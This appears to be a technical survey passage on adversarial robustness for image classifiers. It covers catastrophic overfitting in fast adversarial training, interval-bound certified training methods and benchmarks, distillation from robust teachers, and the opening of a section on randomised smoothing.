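Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network with plain FGSM and saved it every few dozen batches to track the collapse in robustness. The steepest part lasted 75 batches, about a fifth of one pass through the data. Within 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The collapse did not show in the training log because the training attack kept failing. Even under a three-step PGD attack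 with small steps, robust accuracy was 86%.

### How a full step overshoots

The single step relies on local linearity, meaning the loss rises in a nearly straight line within the budget. Let t be the distance moved in the attack's direction, in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8. Early in training, the loss on an image might be L(t) = 0.5 + 0.25t. The full step finds the maximum, 2.5, at t = 8. Training lowers the loss there, and on a straight line this also lowers it everywhere between t = 0 and t = 8.

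But the network can also lower the loss at t = 8 by bending the curve:

$$L(t)=0.5+t-0.125\,t^2$$

The loss now peaks at 2.5 when t = 4 and falls back to 0.5 at t = 8. At the peak, the correct class has a probability of about 0.08, so the network is wrong if there are ten classes. At the full step, the probability is 0.61, the same as for the unaltered image. PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak in two steps, but FGSM takes the full step and produces an image that is no harder to classify than the original. From then on, FGSM training is in effect training on clean images, which explains why clean accuracy rises.

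*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Its accuracy under FGSM was high for steps of 6/255 but dropped sharply for steps of 2/255. In Pan's runs, the training attack's direction began to diverge from PGD's direction 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy fell, so the bending precedes the collapse.

The random start helps because it varies where the step ends. Suppose a colour value starts anywhere between −8 and 8, and the attack raises it by 10 and clips it at 8. It ends at exactly 8 about 63% of the time and somewhere between 2 and 8 otherwise, so the network also trains on points partway along the curve. With a step of 16, it always ends at 8, so the random start no longer protects the network.

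Once the curve has bent, little in the training loss pushes the network back. Pan interpolated linearly between a running average of the weights, which was still robust, and the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by about 70%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) instead describes the collapse as the network forgetting features that several classes share. The two accounts are compatible, but the second explains what the network forgets better than why training on single-step attacks makes it forget.

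### What the remedies cost

Most remedies try to keep the loss close to linear around each training image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), adds a penalty that grows as the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point differ more in direction. Minimizing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which is slow. ELLE, a penalty from 2024 that is faster to compute, uses two random points within the perturbation budget and a third on the line between them. It penalizes the difference between the loss at the third point and the average of the losses at the other two, weighted by the third point's position.

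N-FGSM (2022) draws the random start from a wider range, typically twice the budget, and does not clip the result. This adds no computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) offers a reason why the method works. Of four ways of altering training images, only random noise made the loss more linear.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained more than twenty methods under the same conditions, with an 18-layer network, a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 100 passes through the data. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over three runs, and training time in minutes. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

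| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 33 | 14.9 ± 3.8% | 135 |
| Free | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 33 | 13.5 ± 0.1% | 138 |
| Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 32 | 16.3 ± 0.7% | 135 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 32 | 18.8 ± 0.1% | 136 |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 94 | 17.9 ± 0.2% | 599 |
| ELLE | 32.5 ± 25.3% | 49 | 18.8 ± 0.2% | 321 |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 49 | 10.2 ± 0.4% | 255 |
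| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 43 | 19.9 ± 0.1% | 191 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 117 | 19.8 ± 0.2% | 476 |

Plain FGSM avoids a near-zero score only because Pan and Yao used early stopping based on accuracy under PGD. N-FGSM gets most of the available gain without extra computation. GradAlign does no better and takes longer than PGD training on Tiny-ImageNet, which defeats its original purpose there. ELLE's very large spread on CIFAR-10 would be consistent with two normal runs and one near 3%. Its average under ten-step PGD was still 50.7%, so selecting networks by PGD score did not catch the failure.

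NuAT, which penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, is among the best methods on CIFAR-10 and the worst in the table on Tiny-ImageNet. The weight on its penalty seems to be the reason. In Pan's experiments with a similar penalty, a weight of 4 worked well on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, a weight of 4 gave only 11.2%, while a weight of 1 gave 26.6%. Searching for such settings can easily use up the time saved by faster training, since four N-FGSM runs on CIFAR-10 take longer than one PGD run.

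Teymourian and colleagues designed SORA to work with one group of settings everywhere. It estimates how far to step from how much the slope changes. If the loss curve is quadratic, its slope is g at the start and g′ after a trial step of length s, then the peak is at

$$t^*=\frac{s}{1-g'/g}$$

In the example above, the slope is 1 at the image and −1 after the full step of 8, so the estimated peak is at 8/2 = 4. SORA replaces s with a constant, averages the slope ratio over earlier batches, and picks a random step for each colour value between zero and the estimate. It needs no extra passes because training already computes both gradients.

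On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, SORA scored 35.5% under AutoAttack and N-FGSM scored 1.9%. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for the older methods, but found none that did well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. A method's resistance to collapse on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that it will resist collapse on other kinds of images.

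Pan's method reverses a collapse after it begins. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best, the program resets the network to the running average of its weights. With a new training loss, the method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 in about half the time PGD training takes. Without the reset, two of four runs collapsed.

The evidence for the reset is limited. It had to act in only one of the four protected runs, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The result also depends heavily on when the reset acts. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, the same run ended at 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset cannot rescue plain FGSM training, because the average drifts along with the weights in that case.

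### A loss borrowed from certified training

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the example, any such bound must be at least 2.5, however low the loss is at the full step, so bending the curve does not fool it. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether adding such a bound to single-step training would prevent the collapse. Their main loss, Exp-IBP, is

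$$L_{\text{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

L_adv is the loss on the attacked image, and L_IBP is a bound computed from the range of values each layer can take (explained in a later section). The coefficient α runs from 0 (ordinary adversarial training) to 1 (no attack). Computing the bound takes about two extra forward passes. A simpler penalty, ForwAbs, limits how much these ranges can widen and takes one extra pass.

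On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 30 passes through the data. Plain FGSM collapsed about halfway through training with perturbations of up to 8/255, and by the third pass with perturbations of up to 24/255. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs prevented both collapses. The researchers then trained a seven-layer network for 160 passes, using N-FGSM as the attack in Exp-IBP, and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

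| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| N-FGSM | 37.8% | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.4% | 20.7% | 14.8% | 3.3% |
| Bound only (α = 1) | 29.4% | 21.7% | 16.7% | 3.8% |
| Ten-step PGD | 40.1% | 21.1% | 15.1% | 6.2% |

Exp-IBP clearly prevents the failure, but for perturbations of 16/255 and above on CIFAR-10, training with the bound alone works better, so the single-step attack contributes little there. The accuracies are also very low, considering that guessing would get 10%.

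Tuning for robustness greatly reduced clean accuracy. On the 18-layer network, a coefficient chosen for perturbations of 24/255 also greatly reduced robust accuracy at 12/255. On CIFAR-100, PGD training was better throughout. A third loss, a weighted sum of L_adv and L_IBP, caused a collapse on photographs of house numbers, where N-FGSM alone did not.

### Larger budgets, longer training and ImageNet

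Single-step training now works well at 8/255 on small images. The best methods match PGD training with averaged weights in less than half the time, even over 100 passes through the data. The simplest versions still depend partly on luck. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 49.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a differently shaped step, using 1.42 times as much compute as FGSM. The same recipe with the usual step reached 49.3% in two runs and collapsed in the third.

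Longer training makes a collapse more likely. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that random starts work by preserving robustness when a collapse occurs, not by preventing collapses. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, N-FGSM stayed robust for 160 passes at 8/255. At 16/255 its robust accuracy was 7.1% with a margin of error of 11 points, which suggests that some runs collapsed and others did not. At 24/255 essentially all runs collapsed.

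Most of the evidence for full ImageNet still comes from the early results at 2/255 and 4/255. The 2026 studies use only smaller versions of the dataset. On ImageNet-100, which has 100 of the classes, SORA scored 18.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM 15.5% and plain FGSM zero. *Generalist++* (2025), which uses full ImageNet, says few people run adversarial training at that scale because of the computation required. Its experiments at 4/255 reduce the computation by cutting the attack from ten PGD steps to three, rather than to one.

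## Certified training with interval bounds

Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss so that a program can later prove, for many inputs, that no change within the budget alters the answer. Most current methods get this bound from interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates lower and upper bounds on every value inside the network. IBP gives looser bounds than the alternatives, but training with it usually works better.

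### How interval bound propagation works

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, every colour value of an image x can end up anywhere between x − ε and x + ε. IBP stores this range as a centre μ and a radius r, which start at x and ε. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where |W| is W with the minus signs removed. As with the worst ℓ∞ change to a linear classifier, only the size of each weight matters for the radius, not its sign. Convolutional layers are linear too and follow the same rule.

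Between linear layers, most image networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values alone. Its output never falls as its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range, turning a range from l to u into one from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

The bounds become loose when a layer combines values that depend on the same input. Take the function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\qquad 0\le x\le 1$$

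The ReLUs don't change their inputs here, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1 for every x. IBP starts with a centre of 0.5 and a radius of 0.5. After the first layer, x + 1 lies in [1, 2] and x lies in [0, 1]. The subtraction then gives a centre of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 and a radius of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so IBP returns [0, 2]. The lower bound of 0 would require x = 0 in the first term and x = 1 in the second, which interval arithmetic allows because it treats the two terms as independent.

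Merging the final comparison of class scores into the last layer avoids one such error. Suppose two scores are 2h + 1 and h, with h between 0 and 1. Bounding each score separately gives a range of 0 to 3 for their difference. Subtracting the formulas first gives h + 1, which lies between 1 and 2.

### From bounds to a training loss

For each wrong class i, let z̲ᵢ be the IBP lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of class i. If every z̲ᵢ is above zero, no allowed change can alter the answer. Putting these bounds into the usual cross-entropy loss gives

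$$\overline{L}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq y}e^{-\underline{z}_i}\Big)$$

The certified loss is never less than the true worst-case loss. Suppose f above is the correct class's score minus the score of the only other class. Its true minimum is 1, so the true worst-case loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. IBP's lower bound on f is 0, which gives a certified loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69. IBP also can't prove that the classification is robust, because a difference of 0 would be a tie.

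Training can lower this loss by making the network more robust or by making its bounds tighter. For example, a network could produce the constant 1 from a bias alone, and IBP would then return exactly 1. Certified training therefore favours networks that interval arithmetic can analyse well, which reduces accuracy. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) used CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that reaches 91.27% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with ordinary training. With IBP training at 8/255, it reached 48.51%.

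Training on IBP bounds takes about twice as much computation per batch as ordinary training, while ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much. But IBP training needs many passes through the data, usually 160 to 260 on CIFAR-10, so its total computation can match that of a short run of adversarial training.

### Warm-up and the gradual rise of ε

Each linear layer multiplies the interval's radius by the absolute values of its weights, so an untrained network can have enormous output ranges. If the absolute weights entering each neuron add up to 10, seven layers can multiply the radius by ten million, and a starting radius of 8/255 would grow to more than 300,000. A loss calculated from such a wide range gives the network little useful guidance about the picture.

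Developers begin with a warm-up, usually one pass through the data with ordinary training. They then raise ε from zero to its final value over a ramp-up period, commonly exponentially for the first quarter and linearly after that. For a final ε of 8/255, Mao and colleagues used 120 of 240 passes for the ramp-up.

The original IBP method needed hundreds of passes over the training data for its ramp-up. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with three changes that nearly all later methods share. They chose starting weights that keep the ranges from growing, added a temporary penalty on wide ranges, and put batch normalisation before every ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales each value using its average and spread over the current batch.

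The original method also mixed ordinary loss with certified loss, lowering the weight on ordinary loss from 1 to 0 during the ramp-up. Several later groups dropped this mixture as unnecessary. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that it mattered a great deal. Their best IBP-trained networks often kept a larger weight on ordinary loss than earlier researchers used, and had longer warm-ups and ramp-ups.

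### Why tighter bounds often train worse

IBP bounds a ReLU very loosely when its input could be positive or negative. If the input z lies in [−1, 1], IBP allows any output from 0 to 1, whatever z is. A tighter relaxation, the convex hull, keeps the output between ReLU(z) and the straight line (z + 1)/2, so an input of −1 can only give 0. CROWN, a widely used verification method, bounds each ReLU with straight lines and traces these bounds back to the image. It returns exactly 1 for the function f above, because the two copies of x cancel.

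Surprisingly, networks trained on bounds tighter than IBP's usually have lower certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to a less smooth loss, which can jump when the weights change slightly. Such a jump can occur in CROWN, which uses either zero or z itself as the lower line for an uncertain ReLU, depending on which side of zero holds more of the range. As the range shifts from [−1, 0.99] to [−1, 1.01], the lower bound at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1. Gradient descent works poorly with such jumps, which IBP avoids because its bounds change continuously.

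CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses IBP for the hidden layers and CROWN's linear bounds only for the final scores. It takes about four times as much computation per batch as ordinary training. In the CTBench results on CIFAR-10, it had a higher certified accuracy than IBP at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but a lower one at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). Similarly, Kaulen and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP did better at 2/255 when it kept the tighter bounds to the end of training, but at 8/255 it had to finish on almost pure IBP. So the paradox is strongest at large budgets, and a somewhat tighter bound can help at small ones.

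### What interval analysis cannot certify

Interval analysis has some limits that better training cannot remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness requirement on those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their 2020 theorem is more encouraging. It shows that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact interval bounds.

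These results are compatible. The 2021 theorem shows that for any given network, there is a requirement that interval bounds cannot verify, while the 2020 theorem shows that for a given function, a suitable network exists. The 2020 theorem does not show that this network is small or that gradient descent will find it.

Mao and colleagues measured how close the interval bounds of trained networks come to the best possible bounds. At small perturbation budgets, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest interval bounds, which suggests that forcing the bounds to be tight keeps a network from learning much of what it could. At large budgets, all networks had much tighter bounds, and loosening them no longer reliably helped.

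### SABR and MTL-IBP

The IBP loss overestimates the worst-case loss and the loss on an attacked image underestimates it, so newer methods aim for a loss between the two. SABR, from 2023, applies IBP to a small part of the budget. It uses a PGD attack to find a change with a high loss, then places a box with radius τε around the altered image, shifting the box if necessary to keep it within the budget. It trains on the IBP loss for this box alone. With ε = 8/255 and τ = 0.7, the box has a radius of 5.6/255 and its centre can be at most 2.4/255 from the original image.

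Interval bound propagation (IBP) has less error on a smaller box. For the function f, IBP on the full range gives [0, 2]. With τ = 0.1, the radius of x falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and IBP gives [0.9, 1.1]. The loss is then 0.34, close to the true worst case of 0.31.

MTL-IBP, from 2024, keeps the full box and takes a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{MTL}}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}+\alpha\,\overline{L}$$

L_adv is the loss on an attacked image. For f, L_adv is 0.31 and the IBP loss is 0.69, so the combined loss is 0.50 with α = 0.5 and 0.32 with α = 0.01. Mao and colleagues got their best results with α = 0.5 at 8/255 and α = 0.01 at 2/255. Even the smaller weight matters because the IBP loss of a network with loose bounds can be very large.

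The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP are no longer true upper bounds, because SABR ignores most of the allowed changes and MTL-IBP averages a bound that is too high with one that is too low. A low training loss therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is robust, and a separate program has to prove it by checking all the allowed changes after training. Each method also takes as much computation as IBP and its attack combined. MTL-IBP with a single-step attack takes about three times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, and with eight steps about ten times.

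### Branch-and-bound verification

Networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP are often robust on images where quick bounds cannot prove robustness. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, quick bounds certified 51.35% of CIFAR-10 test images and a complete verifier certified 63.24%. At 8/255, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Complete verifiers use branch and bound, which works as follows:

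1. Calculate a lower bound on the difference between the correct score and every other score. If it is above zero, the image is safe.
2. Otherwise, run an attack. If it succeeds, the image is not safe.
3. If neither step settles the matter, pick a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative and split the problem into those two cases.
4. Repeat the procedure on each case until every case is safe or an attack succeeds.

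Splitting on the sign of a ReLU's input makes that ReLU linear in each case, so it adds no error. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. The lead is never below 0.5, but IBP bounds each ReLU separately, as if both could reach 1 at once, and returns a lower bound of −0.5. One split on the sign of x is enough to prove that the lead is always positive, because one of the ReLUs is zero in each case and the bound rises to 0.5.

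Verifying a network can require checking over a billion cases if thirty of its ReLUs are uncertain, meaning their inputs could be either positive or negative. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Certified training helps by leaving few ReLUs uncertain. In Mao and colleagues' IBP-trained network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, about 1% of neurons were uncertain, compared with 1.5% to 3.4% for MTL-IBP.

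Adversarially trained networks are much harder to verify. Mao and colleagues tried to verify each of theirs on the first ten test images and proved none of the images safe within 1,000 seconds per image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) tested 500 images with a limit of 600 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an adversarially trained CNN7 reached a certified accuracy of 1.2%, while a certified network of the same design reached 64.4%. However, the adversarially trained network reached 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, so a sample of ten images can be misleading.

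### Timeouts and rounding errors

When a verifier runs out of time before proving an image robust, researchers count the image as a failure, so certified accuracy depends partly on the time limit and the hardware. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying ten MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours verifying eleven SABR networks, or 130 to 145 hours per network. A limit of 100 seconds reduced the totals to 208 and 227 hours, a factor of six or seven, although Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold.

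The shorter limit lowered certified accuracy somewhat but hardly changed which networks performed best. A developer can compare networks using the shorter limit and save the longer one for the final choice.

A proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic and computers round their results. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format keeps only about seven digits. Attackers can exploit this rounding. In 2021, Jia and Rinard found altered images that fooled a network even though a complete verifier had certified it as safe on them. Such failures need inputs or weights very close to the limit of what the verifier accepts, so they probably have little effect on average certified accuracy, but they matter to anyone who relies on the proof for a particular input. A verifier can avoid the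 problem by rounding every bound outwards, which takes more computation and gives slightly looser bounds.

### Older methods catch up when researchers tune them properly

Papers proposing new methods usually compared them with published results from earlier groups, which had used different training schedules, time limits and amounts of tuning. Mao and colleagues put the main methods into one software library, CTBench. They trained CNN7 with each method, searched systematically for good settings, and verified every network with the same program and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

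They also found mistakes in existing code. Some programs calculated batch normalisation statistics from only part of a batch, and others changed those statistics partway through a training step. These errors are easy to miss because the network still trains, though it ends up worse.

Almost every method had higher certified accuracy in CTBench than in its published results. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, the published certified error was 6.38% for the best method and 6.90% for IBP, about 8% higher in relative terms. In CTBench, the figures were 6.05% and 6.20%, a relative difference of only about 2.5%.

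Kaulen and colleagues went further and tuned each method for both clean and certified accuracy. A developer can usually trade one for the other, so testing a single network reveals little about a method. They looked for the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on one kind of accuracy without doing worse on the other. For each method and budget, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings with quick verification, and a complete verifier then checked the most promising networks.

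The table shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The second row for each method reports results for the network that Kaulen and colleagues picked from their front to compare with CTBench.

| Method | Tuned by | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.49 / 55.99% | 48.51 / 35.28% | 26.77 / 19.82% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99% | 50.98 / 35.35% | 32.12 / 21.60% |
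| CROWN-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 67.60 / 57.11% | 48.25 / 32.59% | 28.44 / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 / 60.94% | 52.47 / 34.41% | 30.82 / 22.20% |
| SABR | Mao and colleagues | 77.86 / 63.61% | 52.71 / 35.34% | 30.58 / 20.96% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44% | 56.06 / 34.26% | 42.10 / 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.82 / 64.41% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 35.97 / 27.73% |
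| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54% | 54.18 / 35.27% | 39.75 / 30.67% |

At a perturbation budget of 2/255, better tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy by almost nine points and its certified accuracy by four, bringing it within four points of the newer methods on both measures. Plain IBP still trails them, and on Tiny ImageNet its certified accuracy is nine points below MTL-IBP's. The newer methods do improve on the older ones when the budget is small. Of the two, SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy.

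### No progress at 8/255

At 8/255, all four methods contribute networks to the combined front, and their certified accuracies are nearly the same. Clean accuracy has improved by several points since 2021, but certified accuracy has hardly changed. Shi and colleagues' 2021 version of IBP reached 34.97%, and no network in the table exceeds 35.41%. Repeated training runs with identical settings can differ by about half a point.

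Better verification would not help much either. In CTBench, attacks reduced the MTL-IBP network's accuracy to 36.02% at this budget, so its true robust accuracy lies between 35.41% and 36.02%. A CNN7 trained with PGD had about the same accuracy under AutoAttack, 35.93%, but its clean accuracy was 78.71%, compared with 54.28% for the MTL-IBP network. The much higher robust accuracies in the section on adversarial training, up to 73.71% at this budget, come from far larger networks trained on far more images.

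The methods also fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks trained on MNIST with a budget of 0.3. All six failed on 452 of the 10,000 images; if their failures had been independent, they would have shared practically none. This suggests that another variation on the same loss will not recover many of these images.

The ceiling may be specific to ordinary ReLU networks trained on interval bounds. SortNet, whose design limits how fast its output can change, has 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 54.84% clean accuracy. At 2/255, it does much worse than SABR and MTL-IBP.

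### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by their accuracy on the test images and then report accuracy on those same images. With hundreds of combinations of settings to choose from, some will score well by luck. Mao and colleagues did this, and so did Kaulen and colleagues in their main experiments, to keep their results comparable with earlier ones.

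To measure the effect, Kaulen and colleagues set aside a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, repeated the whole search using those images to choose the settings, and tested the chosen networks on the test images. Every front at 2/255, and nearly every front at 8/255, was worse than the one from tuning on the test images. Some of the drop could come from having fewer images to train on, but a drop is also what one would expect if the original search had picked settings that happened to do well on the test images. The accuracies in the table above are therefore probably too high as estimates for new images, though each proof remains valid.

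The search also trained each combination only once. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected networks three times, some no longer belonged on the front. They treat differences of half a point or less as noise, and most of the claimed differences at 8/255 are that small.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

The most recent gains come from distillation, in which a student network learns partly by imitating a teacher network. In the new methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network, which has better clean accuracy, and the student is a certified network of the same size.

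De Palma's CC-Dist has the student imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last layer. It builds on CC-IBP, a close relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the attacked and worst-case score differences before calculating the loss. CC-Dist adds the penalty

$$\sum_i\max\Big\{(\underline{h}_i-t_i)^2,\;(\overline{h}_i-t_i)^2\Big\}$$

Here tᵢ is the teacher's feature for the unaltered image, and h̲ᵢ and h̄ᵢ are the lower and upper ends of a range for the student's feature. At α = 0 the range shrinks to the student's feature for the attacked image, and at α = 1 it is the full IBP range. Suppose the feature is 1.0 under attack, its IBP range is [0, 3] and the teacher's value is 1.2. With α = 0.5, the mixed range is [0.5, 2], and the penalty is the larger of (0.5 − 1.2)² = 0.49 and (2 − 1.2)² = 0.64, which is 0.64. Training can reduce the penalty by moving the student's feature closer to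 the teacher's or by narrowing the IBP range.

AD-CERT, from Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, uses the teacher's class probabilities instead. It has the form of MTL-IBP, except that the student's answer on the attacked image has to match the teacher's probabilities for the unaltered image:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\hat\delta)\big)+\alpha\,\overline{L}$$

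KL measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however far the correct class's score pulls ahead. A teacher sets a finite target for that lead. For example, if the teacher gives "cat" 0.8 and "dog" 0.1, the best lead for "cat" over "dog" is log 8, or about 2.1. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

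The table again gives clean and certified accuracy. De Palma's figures are averages over six training runs.

| Training | Run by | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CC-IBP, no teacher | De Palma | 79.83 / 63.51% | 54.13 / 34.89% | 41.31 / 26.45% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43% | 55.18 / 35.05% | 43.86 / 27.61% |
| CC-Dist | Melis and colleagues | 81.04 / 59.80% | 54.32 / 34.55% | 43.79 / 23.57% |
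| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21 / 65.08% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 40.06 / 28.19% |

De Palma's comparison is the clearest evidence that a teacher helps, because both networks come from the same code and differ mainly in the added penalty. CC-Dist gained about two points of clean accuracy and one of certified accuracy at the small budgets. At 8/255, it gained one point of clean accuracy, and the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. Adding a teacher to SABR and MTL-IBP raised their clean accuracy by 1.8 to 2.8 points at the small budgets. The teacher itself has to be robust, since teachers with ordinary training produced worse students.

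The comparison between the two distillation methods is less convincing. Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT's certified accuracy is up to 5.4 points higher than CC-Dist's, but this relies on their own run of CC-Dist, which scored almost five points below De Palma's at 2/255. They used a different teacher and the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap. Compared with De Palma's published figures, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is less than a point higher, and its clean accuracy is one to four points lower.

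Careful tuning can also improve results as much as distillation from a teacher. On Tiny ImageNet, an MTL-IBP network tuned by Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher, higher than either distillation method. At 2/255, one of their SABR networks reached 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy, about the same as CC-Dist. Nobody has yet tuned the distillation methods as thoroughly, so it is unclear how much the gains from tuning and distillation add up.

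Distillation adds only one forward pass through the teacher per batch. Most of the extra computation comes from training the teacher beforehand, which took De Palma 30 passes through CIFAR-10 and 100 through Tiny ImageNet. De Palma also trained several candidate teachers and kept the one that produced the best student, so the total computation for teacher training was several times higher.

### Network size, datasets and settings

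Nearly all of these results come from CNN7, which has more than 10 million weights, while the image networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study had up to 316 million. Certified networks are hard to make deeper because the error in interval bounds grows exponentially with the number of layers. Widening them is easier, and some of Kaulen and colleagues' best networks at 2/255 used a wider CNN7.

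The largest dataset in these studies is ImageNet, with images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. At a budget of 1/255, CC-Dist had 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy. Training took about four days on one GPU and verification about twelve. De Palma notes that branch and bound is too slow to check inputs as they arrive, so users of a deployed classifier could not rely on it to learn which answers are safe.

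Verification can take much longer than training, even on small images. Melis and colleagues spent about 7 hours training AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and about 73 hours certifying it. At 8/255, where quick bounds settle most images, certification took 10 hours.

The methods are also specific to ℓ∞ budgets, which limit the change to each colour value separately. Intervals describe such limits well but fit an ℓ2 budget poorly, so ℓ2 certificates rely on other techniques.

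Finding good settings is perhaps the hardest part for a developer. Kaulen and colleagues searched over 14 settings for MTL-IBP, including the length of the ramp-up, the strength of the attack, and whether to train with a larger budget than the one used in testing. Many of these settings interact, and the best values change with the budget and the dataset. The search took 237 hours for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 1,577 hours for Tiny ImageNet, each on one H100 GPU. Half the trials were often enough to come close to the full result, but some important improvements appeared only in the last quarter of the search.

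## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so it avoids two problems with interval bounds, which get looser with every layer and fit ℓ2 budgets poorly. A program adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a short calculation proves that no small ℓ2 change to the image can alter the result. Smoothing works with networks of any design and size, so it gave researchers their first certificates on full-size ImageNet photographs.

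### From votes to a certified radius

Let f be an ordinary network, which the literature calls the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under noise:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every colour value. The malware detectors that vote on randomly shortened files use the same idea, but they delete parts of the file instead of adding noise.

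Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for g, but their certified radii were smaller than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares can support. Suppose f gives class A with probability at least p_A under noise, and every other class with probability at most p_B. Then g returns A for every change with an ℓ2 length below

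$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In practice researchers give all the remaining probability to the runner-up, so p_A = p, p_B = 1 − p, and the radius becomes σΦ⁻¹(p).

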